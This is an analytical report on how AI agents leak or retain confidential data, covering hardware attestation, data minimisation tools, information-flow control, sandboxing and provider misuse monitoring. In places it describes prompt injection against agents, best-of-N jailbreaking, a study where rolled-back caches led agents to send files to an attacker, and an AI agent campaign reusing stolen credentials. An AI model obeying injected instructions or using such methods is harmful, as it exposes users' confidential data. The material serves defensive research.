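Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, is a good example of how much engineering the conditions for non-retention require. The device encrypts each request directly to machines it has checked, so Apple's load balancers can't read it. The software deletes the user's data after answering. Each machine also generates new random storage keys whenever it restarts and never saves them, so anything left on its disk from before the restart becomes unreadable.

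Apple also removed the tools its engineers would normally use to look inside a server. The machines have no general-purpose logging and no remote shell through which an administrator could type commands. Only records whose format Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave a machine. An engineer can still see that a machine is failing, but shouldn't be able to see the request that caused the failure.

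Users' devices send data only to machines whose measurements appear in a public log. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove them without detection, so it can't run a special version for a day and then erase the evidence. It publishes the compiled software behind each entry up to 90 days later, and until then devices may send data to a version that outside researchers haven't been able to inspect. Apple promised source code only for some security-critical parts, so researchers have to analyse the rest in compiled form, which is slower.

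PCC now also runs outside Apple's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026 that PCC would handle some requests on Google Cloud, using Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so a single dishonest or hacked vendor shouldn't be able to defeat it. Google Cloud says the software managing the host machines is open source. Apple phased in these protections over a summer preview period, so early users did not have all of them at first.

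Even PCC still uses ordinary audits alongside attestation. According to Apple (2025), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined the controls Apple had over preparing PCC hardware in the year to July 2025. A signature can't show whether someone tampered with a server before it reached the data centre, so people have to check for that.

### Private AI Compute

Google introduced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, the system lets the company's AI features use large Gemini models in the cloud while keeping personal information inside a protected environment. The models run on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Google says administrators have no access to the protected programs, and that the machines attest to each other before exchanging user data.

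Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system. NCC Group (2025) assigned ten consultants for a total of 100 person-days, including 44 on work that covered the code of one server, the settings that restrict outgoing calls, and a relay that hides users' internet addresses. The consultants found that an attacker could sometimes identify users from the timing of traffic through the relay. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users makes the timing hard to interpret. The flaw could expose who sent a request but not its contents. Checking a signature on the code would not reveal this kind of problem.

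The review also shows roughly how much work it takes to establish that a measured program behaves well. A law firm won't spend 100 person-days reviewing a PDF converter, so it would have to rely on a public review that many customers share, and check whether that review covers the version now running.

In September 2026 Google announced that it would add lasting storage to Private AI Compute. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes a "persistent memory layer" that works across a user's devices, and *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports it as a plan. Users may well want an assistant that remembers them, but a customer who had taken "attested" to mean "stateless" would now be wrong about the same product, even if every signature was valid.

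### Attacks on the hardware

Callers have the least control over the requirement that the hardware be sound. In 2025, several academic teams published physical attacks on TEEs in Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker puts a small device between the processor and its memory, then watches or manipulates the encrypted data passing through. Some teams recovered keys used to sign attestation reports. With one of those keys, an attacker could forge a report that passes the caller's checks for a machine with no protection.

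Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. That is a reasonable answer when the server is in a well-guarded data centre. If the conversion company rents machines from a large cloud provider, its own staff can't open them, so someone at the cloud provider would have to help. The answer is much less reassuring if the conversion company owns its servers, because the people the firm is trying to check would then have physical access. A standard attestation report identifies the processor but not the building it is in, so the firm has to ask separately where the server is.

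System designers disagree about whether to plan for physical attacks. Bodea and colleagues exclude them from Omega's guarantees, along with side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use). Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might get hold of a PCC machine. It photographs the components during manufacturing, fits a switch that detects tampering, and has an outside observer monitor further checks at the data centre. It also hides users' identities from the systems that route requests, so an attacker who controlled one machine couldn't direct a particular person's requests to it.

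### Relying on chip makers

Even if the hardware works perfectly, the caller has to trust the company that certifies it. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2025) objected that a TEE's manufacturer holds the keys and could share access, willingly or under compulsion. Sokolov similarly argues that attestation shifts trust to the hardware vendor rather than removing the need for it. This may still be an improvement for the law firm, because AMD has no particular interest in steel contracts and a false certificate discovered in one case would damage its business with every other customer.

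The argument is weaker when the operator also supplies the hardware. With Private AI Compute on TPUs, users rely on Google for both the service and the chips that attest to its code. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, Amazon both ran the cloud and signed the reports. Apple's use of two independent vendors addresses this problem best among these systems, though few companies could afford to copy it. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, published in November 2026, reports that a newer Google product, its first confidential TPU, relies on AMD processors, probably because Google's audited security software doesn't run on its own Axion chips.

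### How few tools offer it

An agent today probably could not find an attested converter through MCP. Metere writes that public MCP servers publish no attestation, but doesn't give a count. Even Google's Gmail server, the reason Metere began the project, lacks the signed document the design requires. Metere's host makes an exception for it, relying on a signed extension from the host's own developer. Hardware attestation requires more of an operator than publishing a signed document, so it is probably no more common.

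Research on MCP has also concentrated on signatures. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) reviews defences that include signed tool lists and signed messages. These help a host establish who wrote a tool list or message, but not what code a server is running.

The main obstacles for a conversion company would probably be opening its code to reviewers, making its builds reproducible and giving up the logs its engineers use to fix failed conversions. Server prices are probably a smaller obstacle. Jin and colleagues' protected machine cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one, but that was $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or roughly $140 a month instead of $8.

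A firm that can't find an attested converter could rent a confidential virtual machine and run open-source conversion software on it. The firm would choose the code and settings and could use attestation to check that the cloud company had started the machine without altering them.

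## Sending less data and limiting what a tool can reach

If the law firm converts the scan on its own computer, the outside converter never receives the contract and cannot keep it, so the converter's retention period, code and hardware no longer matter. The same applies to any single fact the firm leaves out of a call. Nobody can steal that fact from the operator's backups, and a court cannot order the operator to preserve it.

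Verification also takes more work as the number of tools grows, because the firm has to check each tool separately and check it again when it changes. Software that trims the data in outgoing calls runs on the firm's side and works with every tool, including those whose operators don't answer questions. Supporters of this view would therefore have the firm work on withholding data before checking who keeps it.

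### Rewriting a call before it leaves

Agents often send a tool more data than it needs. Li and Xu gave three models from 2024 20 everyday requests that contained personal information. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls included sensitive data that the tool didn't need. For example, all three models named the doctor and the couples counselling in the title of a calendar event, where "Appointment" would have been enough. Explicit privacy instructions reduced the share to between 36% and 76%, depending on the model. Newer models may send less unneeded data.

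Li and Xu built ToolMinimize, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and rewrites the arguments of each call. In their main example, a user asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The model puts the hospital's name and full address in the location field. ToolMinimize then works in four steps:

1. It searches the arguments for ten categories of sensitive data, using text patterns and a list of revealing places. Here it finds the hospital's name, which suggests a diagnosis, along with the street address and the ZIP code.
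2. It calculates a privacy cost for the call.
3. It works out what the tool needs from the tool's schema and from rules for common kinds of tool. A weather service needs a city.
4. It rewrites the arguments. It can delete an optional field, replace a value with a vaguer one, insert an invented but valid value, or shorten something like a map coordinate. Here it sends "New York, NY".

The privacy cost is a sum over the sensitive items in the call:

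PC = Σ *S* × *E* × *N*

*S* is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. *E* is the exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data-processing agreement. *N* is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it doesn't. The hospital's name scores 4 and the other two items score 3 each, so the original call totals 10 and the rewritten one totals 0. A signed agreement would lower *E* to 0.8, which would reduce the original call's total by only a fifth. Li and Xu chose these weights themselves, but their ranking of the methods they compared stayed the same under 110 variations.

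On 307 calls written by live models, ToolMinimize reduced the privacy cost by 81.2% to 92.0%, with a typical delay of under 2 milliseconds. Every rewritten call was valid, meaning it had the fields the tool required, but a valid call can still be useless to the user. When Li and Xu ran 20 tasks against simulated tools, 16 gave an equivalent result. The other four were maps tasks, and ToolMinimize had removed the addresses they needed.

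These reductions count only the data that ToolMinimize detected. Its standard patterns detected 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and adding a small language-processing model raised this to 73.9%. An optional extra step uses a large language model to judge whether each item is essential to the task, which raised the reductions to between 85.1% and 95.6%. That step takes about 0.8 seconds per call, and the model has to process the sensitive data, so the firm would need to run the model somewhere it already trusts.

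### Labels that follow the data

An agent might read a confidential memo, summarise it, and send the summary outside the firm in a message that repeats none of the memo's words. A search for sensitive text could easily miss this. Information-flow control instead labels data when the agent reads it, applies the same label to anything the agent makes from that data, and checks the label before each tool call.

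Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system called Fides that they built at Microsoft. A confidentiality label can be the set of people and organisations allowed to read something. If the agent combines two pieces of data with reader sets *S*₁ and *S*₂, only those in both sets may read the result:

*S*_new = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂

A call may go ahead only if all its recipients, *R*, are permitted readers of the data it carries, or *R* ⊆ *S*.

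Suppose the firm has approved the converter for the supply contract and labels the scan {lawyer, partner, converter}. When the agent tries to send the scan to the converter, the host allows the call because the only recipient is on the label. The returned text gets the same label.

The agent then reads a memo, labelled {lawyer, partner}, about how much the client would pay to leave the contract early. It writes a summary based on both documents and tries to send it to the converter to make a PDF. The summary's label is {lawyer, partner, converter} ∩ {lawyer, partner}, which leaves {lawyer, partner}. The converter isn't on that label, so the host blocks the call, even if the summary never quotes the memo.

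Fides also labels data as trusted or untrusted to guard against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page to make the agent do something its user never asked for. Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against an agent without checks. With the checks on, none succeeded by the researchers' count, which left out cases that AgentDojo had misclassified or that the rules allowed.

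The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Average task completion across the four settings fell from 84% without checks to 50% with Fides. Fides did better than an ordinary agent with the same checks because it keeps restricted data in variables. The model receives only a variable's name, and the host fills in the contents when it makes a call. With o1, an early reasoning model, Fides's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points, so completion would probably fall less with current models.

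Some of the lost work comes from labels that spread too far. In a simple system, everything the model writes after reading the memo inherits the memo's label, so the host would block even a search for the next public holiday. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined calls to language models in 2,103 groups of related open-source projects and found that 12% to 14% of the inputs had no influence on the output. Their tool measures how strongly a model attends to each input and learns which labels it can drop. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels. If the tool misses a real influence, a secret can continue without its label. The user can set a target for that error, such as 1%.

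A newer system, FlowSeal, takes its labels from existing records, such as email senders and document permissions. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) had an outsider try to trick an agent into revealing someone's private records. Under one kind of attack, the agent leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items when its only defence was written instructions, and 0.5% with FlowSeal. With FlowSeal, the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. But in a test where the owner would have agreed to share the records, only 32.7% of them reached the person asking, compared with 61.0% or more with the other defences. The agent often failed to ask for consent.

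In May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that Fides was available in the company's Agent Framework. Microsoft describes the feature as experimental.

Information-flow control limits who receives data, but it doesn't control what they do with it. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that CaMeL, a well-known system of this kind, assumes that tools do only what they declare. Shim and colleagues make the same assumption for FlowSeal. Once the firm lists the converter as an allowed recipient on the contract's label, the converter can keep the contract forever without breaking any of the flow-control rules.

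Fides also controls only direct flows of data. If the agent contacts an insolvency specialist only when a contract contains a certain clause, the specialist can learn something about the contract from being contacted, whatever the message says.

### Limiting what a tool can reach

Most firms could start with simpler limits that don't require labels. Microsoft advises designers to assume that an agent could, by mistake or on an attacker's behalf, take any action it can take for a user. It is therefore safest to restrict the agent before the task starts.

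The firm can keep the document on its own machine by running open-source text-recognition software locally, in a sandbox with no network access. Shi and colleagues found a supposedly local PDF converter that uploads files to an outside service. That converter would fail in the sandbox, so the lawyer would not get a converted file, but the contract would stay inside the firm. Deleting the sandbox afterwards removes any extra copies the software saved, provided that it could write only inside the sandbox.

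For tools that need the network, an allowlist names the addresses they may contact and blocks all others, which stops them from sending data to an unknown server. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents that blocks network access by default. When a tool declares that it needs the network, a local proxy lets it reach only listed hosts and records the traffic.

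An allowlist can't stop an approved recipient from keeping what it receives. It would not have stopped postmark-mcp either, since any working allowlist for that tool would have included Postmark's real service. For Grok Build, an allowlist limited to xAI's addresses could have blocked the uploads that went straight to Google's servers, but not those that went through xAI. A sandbox containing only the project would have helped more, because it would have prevented the tool from reading the rest of the user's home directory.

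Narrow, short-lived credentials limit what a tool can fetch. Instead of a password for the firm's whole document store, the host can give the converter a read-only key that opens one file and expires after 15 minutes. The converter can't use the key to browse other clients' files, and a thief who finds it the next day in a carelessly kept log, like those Yan and colleagues describe, can't use it at all. But the converter can still keep what it read before the key expired.

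Using a separate account for each task keeps clients' data apart. If the firm opens a new converter account for each case, an agent working on one case can't retrieve documents the converter stored from another, and a leaked password exposes only one case. The operator may still be able to link the accounts through the firm's payment card or internet address, and closing an account doesn't prove that the operator has deleted its contents.

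### Undoing what a call has changed

Some side effects only become a problem several steps later, so Cordon holds back an agent's changes until it can examine the whole task. It makes changes to local files in a temporary copy and puts outgoing actions, such as emails, in an outbox. At the end, it checks which data influenced each change and whether the agent had permission. If everything passes, Cordon updates the real files and carries out the queued actions; otherwise, it discards the copy and cancels them.

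Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 risky workflows, such as an agent summarising a log that contains a secret key and then posting the summary to colleagues. An ordinary agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so it would probably miss some risks in real use. When a user approved every action, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

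An agent can hold back an email until the task is finished, but it can't delay a document conversion the same way. It needs the converted text to continue, so it has to send out the contract, and thereby disclose it, before the task is finished.

Once an action has taken effect, the host can only try to compensate for it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes pairing each tool operation with another that reverses it, which database researchers call a saga. For example, the paired operation might remove a sharing link the agent created, or ask the converter to delete a contract the agent uploaded, though the converter's operator may not delete every copy. Other actions cannot be reversed, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives sending an email as an example.

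Few agent systems handle any of this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined included any kind of rollback mechanism.

*Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, August 2026) showed that a model's prompt cache can outlast the text it came from, even after a rollback inside the firm's own system. In the tests, an agent read a document naming an attacker's address, and the application rejected that step and deleted it from the transcript. The agent then had to send a sensitive file to an approved recipient. Some sessions kept the old cache and others rebuilt it from the cleaned transcript, but the model received the same new text in both cases.

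Across seven open models, the agent sent the file to the attacker in 25 of 63 test cases with the old cache and in none with a rebuilt cache. Two models failed in all nine of their cases and three in none. Telling the model to distrust rejected content reduced failures from 25 to 14 across five of the models. LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, had the same problem when the researchers combined it with a retained cache, because its rollback function restores the transcript but not the cache.

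This could matter to the law firm if an agent opened the wrong client's contract and the lawyer told it to go back. The transcript would no longer contain the contract, and a host that tracks labels through the transcript would drop the contract's label too. But the model might still draw on the contract when writing the next call to an outside tool.

The host can easily fix this flaw by rebuilding the cache, cutting it back to the point before the mistake, or restoring a saved copy from that point. Each method stopped every failure it was tested against. Caches that look up text by its content don't have this flaw, since they reuse only text that is present in the new request. Zhang and Yang could not tell how commercial providers' hidden caches behave.

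### When the tool needs the sensitive part

The lawyer wants to know which clauses allow early termination. The answer depends on the wording of the clauses and hardly at all on the price of steel or the signers' names, so this looks like an ideal case for sending less data.

Names are harder to remove from a scan because software has to recognize the text before it can find them, and text recognition is the job the firm wanted the converter to do. ToolMinimize searches text, so it would find nothing to remove. An employee could black out the names by hand. The firm could also find them with its own text-recognition software, but then it would no longer need the converter.

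After converting the contract locally, the firm has to decide what to send to the model provider. It could search for "terminate" and send only the matching clauses, but the search might miss a clause that lets either side "withdraw" after 60 days' notice. Sending the full text with the names and prices replaced is more likely to produce a correct answer, but it also reveals more of the contract.

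Some questions can't be answered if the sensitive details are removed. If the lawyer asks whether the client is paying too much for steel, the model needs the price, the quantity and the date. ToolMinimize's four failures had the same cause, since a maps service can't give directions to an address it doesn't have. In these cases the firm can run a model on its own machines or choose an outside recipient carefully, and then it again has to rely on contracts, code reviews, tests or attestation.

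Removing names may also not hide who is involved. Suppose the redacted contract covers 40,000 tonnes of steel plate for the only shipyard in a particular port, with deliveries starting a week after a merger that was in the news. Many people in the steel trade could name the buyer. A job title and a small town can identify a person just as easily. Li and Xu's privacy cost adds up the items one at a time, so it doesn't capture how much more they reveal together.

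An operator can also combine several calls by matching the sensitive items they share. In 13 tasks with more than one call, ToolMinimize reduced the number of shared items from 17 to 5. Replacing a company's name with "Party A" everywhere keeps the text readable but also shows which documents belong together. The file name or the account may then reveal the company's name, especially if the law firm is known for working with one steelmaker.

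Before sending a redacted contract, the firm could ask a colleague who knows the industry but not the deal to try to identify the parties using a search engine. If the colleague can, the firm should treat the contract as unredacted. Even if the colleague can't, the operator might still identify the parties, because it may already hold the other side's copy.

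## Whether a provider can watch for misuse without keeping the data

Even if the law firm converts its scans locally, it will probably send the text to a company that runs a large language model. The firm would like that company to keep nothing. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both argued that keeping nothing is risky with very capable models, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. They disagreed mainly over who should hold the record and who may read it.

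### Why one request may not be enough

A provider that keeps nothing can still run a safety classifier on each request before discarding it, which works when a single prompt is plainly dangerous. But it can't count repeated attempts, so it could miss best-of-N jailbreaking, an example from Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. In this attack, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Even if each variation has only a 1% chance of working, at least one of several hundred will probably succeed.

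Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also covers the theft of customers' credentials. If a thief used the law firm's account to write phishing emails, each request could look like ordinary drafting. The provider would have to compare the requests with the firm's usual traffic to notice the misuse.

A small calculation shows how weak clues add up. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and each request is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. If the requests are independent, then after *n* of them

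odds of an attacker ≈ 2ⁿ / 100,000

One request gives odds of 1 to 50,000, which is no reason to act. Twenty requests give odds of about 10 to 1.

The provider has to store something to make this calculation, but one running number per account would be enough. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), likewise says that a system can't detect behaviour over time without storing something. Anthropic already keeps classifier results for ZDR customers, so a customer can reasonably ask why Anthropic needs the prompts as well.

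The best argument for keeping prompts as well as classifier scores is that a score reflects only what the classifier could recognise when it ran. If researchers discover a new attack, they can search old prompts for it, but the old scores may be useless. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), the purposes Anthropic has given for retention include finding new attacks and jailbreaks and reducing false alarms. But searching old prompts requires the provider to keep everyone's text before anyone knows what to look for.

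### Why customers objected

A stored contract can leak or be read by a reviewer, and a court can order the provider to preserve it, as happened to OpenAI in 2025. Anthropic reports that many of its customers must follow rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal material, and wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff. If they give another company custody of data, they may also have to notify all their own customers and update contracts.

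*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the new models. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions.

Anthropic predicted in an August risk report, quoted in the same article, that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if rivals didn't do the same. A company that takes that risk probably believes the problem is real. OpenAI had a commercial reason to deny the problem, but it also said that checking interactions one at a time was no longer enough.

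### What changed between June and November

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards. Anthropic classed both as "Covered Models", its term for models whose capabilities call for extra precautions. The June version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* required the company to keep prompts and responses for at least 30 days on every platform, even for zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers. Those customers could stay on older models or turn on retention to use the new ones.

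OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August. The next day Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared to confirm that Anthropic was preparing something similar, according to The Stack. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. OpenAI began rolling out PSP in phases on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. EFS entered public beta in November.

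Willing's headline on 2 September announced that Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement. That went too far. As The Stack explained, customers who use EFS still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. The November version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* keeps 30 days as the default for all six models on the list, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Together with Anthropic's developer documentation, it gives a customer four possible arrangements:

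| Models and arrangement | Where prompts and responses go after the reply |
|---|---|
| Older models with the original ZDR terms, now called Legacy ZDR | Anthropic does not store them |
| Covered Models by default | Anthropic or the cloud provider keeps them for at least 30 days |
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with the temporary ZDR option | Anthropic does not store them |
| Covered Models with EFS ZDR | The customer's own cloud storage holds the monitoring data, and Anthropic keeps no copy |

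Anthropic's exceptions for flagged content and legal duties still apply. The temporary option excludes the Mythos models and is open only to eligible customers, mainly for their own internal applications. Anthropic can change or withdraw it. A law firm that signs up for Fable 5.2 without arranging anything else gets the 30-day default.

### How the monitoring works

Under the default rule, automated systems scan the stored conversations and Anthropic's staff can't normally read them. If the systems flag something, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

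EFS moves the stored data into the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic there for signs of cyberattacks, work on biological weapons or stolen credentials. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a case contains no prompts or responses, and that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the monitoring instead of Anthropic.

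Anthropic describes customer-owned storage, customer-managed encryption keys and fully automated review as three separate opt-ins. The law firm could therefore keep the data in its own account but leave human review on, so it should check each setting, not just whether it has "EFS".

OpenAI's PSP appears to store less. Convective, a consultancy that read OpenAI's implementation guide, describes the process for ZDR customers:

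1. A safety classifier refers an interaction for further checking, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's Amazon or Azure storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not delete them sooner.
3. OpenAI keeps an index entry showing where the record is, but no copy of it.
4. Automated systems look for patterns across related records. If they find one, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, and the customer gets the full alert.

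OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff don't see the content unless the customer chooses to share it, for example in an appeal.

Storing only some interactions protects privacy but could miss an attack made up of harmless-looking steps. Suppose the classifier refers none of an attacker's 20 requests and the sampling rule picks each request with a 1% chance. The chance of storing at least two, the minimum needed to see a pattern, is only 1.7%. A higher rate, or a rule that samples whole sessions, would do better.

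Both designs also have trouble with attacks spread over several organisations. Anthropic justified retention partly by the need to connect activity across accounts, but EFS keeps each customer's records in separate storage. An attacker who used stolen keys from ten companies might leave a few requests in each company's records, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain whether EFS can link them. EFS also sends the flags to the customer, which helps an honest law firm whose key was stolen but does little if the customer is the attacker. OpenAI at least receives the category of each alert.

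### What the customer can check

The law firm can check much more under these designs than under an ordinary ZDR promise. It can see in its own storage which records exist and when they expire. Its access logs should show when the provider's software read those records, and if the firm controls the encryption keys, it can cut off that access. It can also open an alert and confirm that it doesn't contain the contract's text.

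It can't check what happens to the text outside its storage. The model provider still has the contract in readable form while answering the request, and the monitoring software has to decrypt a record to analyse it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a promise about what employees can see doesn't cover what the company's systems can see. When that article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper on PSP. Attestation of the monitoring software would give the firm better evidence if somebody had also reviewed the code.

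The firm also takes on a new risk, because its storage may now hold 30 days of confidential conversations. A thief who breaks into the account could read them if the keys are stored there too, and an opposing party could ask a court for them. The firm's security team has to handle the alerts. According to Gogia, ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

### A new model can undo an old check

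Suppose the law firm confirms in May that its agent runs under ZDR, and in June someone switches the host to a newer model. The account, the agreement and the agent's code haven't changed, but the provider may now keep the contract for a month.

If an Anthropic workspace (a subdivision of the account) has ZDR and no exemption, a request to Fable 5 fails with an error message that includes an instruction to enable data retention. The firm can therefore check a workspace by sending a harmless test request. If that error appears, the workspace doesn't have the retention Fable 5 requires. A successful reply is harder to interpret, because the workspace could have ordinary retention, EFS or the temporary exemption.

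An administrator can clear the error by turning on 30-day retention for that workspace. The agent then works again, but its replies don't show that the retention terms have changed. Anthropic doesn't offer ordinary ZDR in a workspace that can reach Covered Models, so requests to older models from the same workspace lose it too. A firm that wants both Covered Models and ordinary ZDR can use separate workspaces.

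According to OpenAI's documentation, once OpenAI notifies a customer that a model is no longer eligible for zero data retention (ZDR), it may keep content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. Human reviewers can't see this content unless the law requires it. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can instead apply "Safety Retention", which lets staff review content that its classifiers flag. The notice goes to the customer, and it won't reach an agent that chooses between models unless somebody updates the host's settings.

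A tool's operator can switch models as well. Forrester warns that any supplier could start using a model like Fable 5 overnight. If the conversion company did so, it would receive the error and the notice, and the law firm would not.

The firm should therefore record the exact model, workspace and features with the result of any retention check, and have the host refuse a new model until somebody repeats the check. Features matter even under EFS, because its ZDR terms don't cover Anthropic's MCP connector, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the system to block features outside those terms.

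### What would settle the dispute

Anthropic and OpenAI have given examples of misuse that spans many requests, but their announcements contain no detection rates. Pogorelec mentions an operation that Anthropic documented in September, in which an AI agent targeting about 50 organisations passed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. This case shows that such attacks happen, but to judge whether retention is worth its drawbacks, customers would also need to know how many such attacks a provider would miss without it.

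A provider could find out by replaying known attacks, mixed with ordinary traffic, through systems with different amounts of memory:

- a classifier that checks each request and remembers nothing
- the same classifier with a running score for each account
- a store of flagged and sampled conversations, as in PSP
- a store of all conversations for 1, 7 or 30 days

The test should set each system to produce the same number of false alarms, because a system that flags everyone would catch every attacker. The provider could then publish the share of attacks each system caught and how early it caught them. Running the test once with customers' records pooled and once with them separated would show how much EFS weakens detection by leaving data with each customer. The test should include attacks that were unknown when the provider trained the classifiers, because they are the best argument for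 keeping full text.

If running scores caught nearly as many attacks as 30 days of conversations, providers would have little reason to require anyone to store the law firm's contract. A large gap in detection rates would justify some retention, and the results for 1 and 7 days would show whether it has to last 30 days. An outside evaluator could run the comparison and publish only the rates, so attackers wouldn't learn which patterns the systems detect.

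## Checking a chain of subcontractors

OpenAI and Anthropic publish who stores what, but the law firm knows much less about the companies behind its PDF converter. Suppose the converter runs on rented cloud servers, pays an OCR company to read the scans, and reports its usage to an analytics firm. The OCR company rents cloud servers too. One contract then leads to data transfers to five companies, and the agent has dealt with only the first.

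| Company | What it receives | What the firm can see from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion company | The whole PDF | What the agent sent, the address it went to and the text that came back |
| Its cloud company | Whatever the converter's servers hold in memory or on disk | Often the cloud company's name, because public records show who owns an internet address |
| OCR company | Images of the pages | Nothing, unless the converter names it as a sub-processor |
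| The OCR company's cloud company | The same images | Nothing |
| Analytics firm | File name, page count, time and customer account | Nothing when an agent makes the call, though a lawyer's browser may contact the firm directly from the converter's upload page |

An agent that checks the converter learns only a little about the other four. If the contract contains personal data, European law makes the converter answerable for its sub-processors, but that doesn't show what they do. The converter's code and a hardware report can show that it sends page images to the OCR company, but not what that company does with them.

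If a canary surfaces, the firm still has to work out which company kept it. Where the canary was placed can help. If only the canary in the file name surfaces, the analytics company is a more likely source than the OCR company, which received only page images.

### What 95% per company adds up to

Suppose each of the five companies has a 95% chance of honouring its terms, and one company's conduct has no bearing on another's. The chance that all five do so is

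0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The 95% figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured such a rate, but it shows how quickly confidence falls along a chain. To be 95% sure of all five companies, the firm would need to be about 99% sure of each. It could also shorten the chain by using a converter that does its own text recognition and uses no analytics firm. That leaves two companies, and confidence in both would be 0.95², or about 90%. Keeping all five and being 98% sure of each gives almost the same result.

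Companies often share suppliers, so their failures are not independent. In 2026, IMDEA Networks extended its earlier study of four chatbots to nine. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports that seven of the chatbots' websites used Google's advertising or tag-management products and all eight Android apps used Google's Firebase. Sentry and Datadog were among the other common suppliers.

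If each company still has a 95% chance of complying, sharing suppliers makes it more likely that the whole chain complies. For example, if the converter and the OCR company rent from the same cloud company, there are four separate chances of failure instead of five, and the chance that every company complies rises from 77% (0.95⁵) to 81% (0.95⁴). No matter how the failures are related, the chance that all five companies comply must be between 75% and 95%, so the 77% for independent companies is close to the worst case.

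When companies share a supplier, more of them can fail at once. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a logging service used by all five changes its default and starts keeping everything, and the rest of each company's 5% risk is independent. The chance that all five comply rises to 0.84, but the chance that all five fail together also rises, from about one in 3.2 million to 2%. Switching to another converter that uses the same logging service wouldn't remove that 2% risk. A shared supplier may also change each company's 95% chance of complying, because a large supplier may have better security but attract more thieves.

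### Trackers behind chatbots

Hidden recipients are easiest to find on websites, where the user's browser makes some of the transfers. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, an IMDEA study by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Le Chat and Meta AI. In May 2026 the researchers asked each about a medical condition and recorded the traffic, varying the cookie settings, the type of account and whether they shared the conversation.

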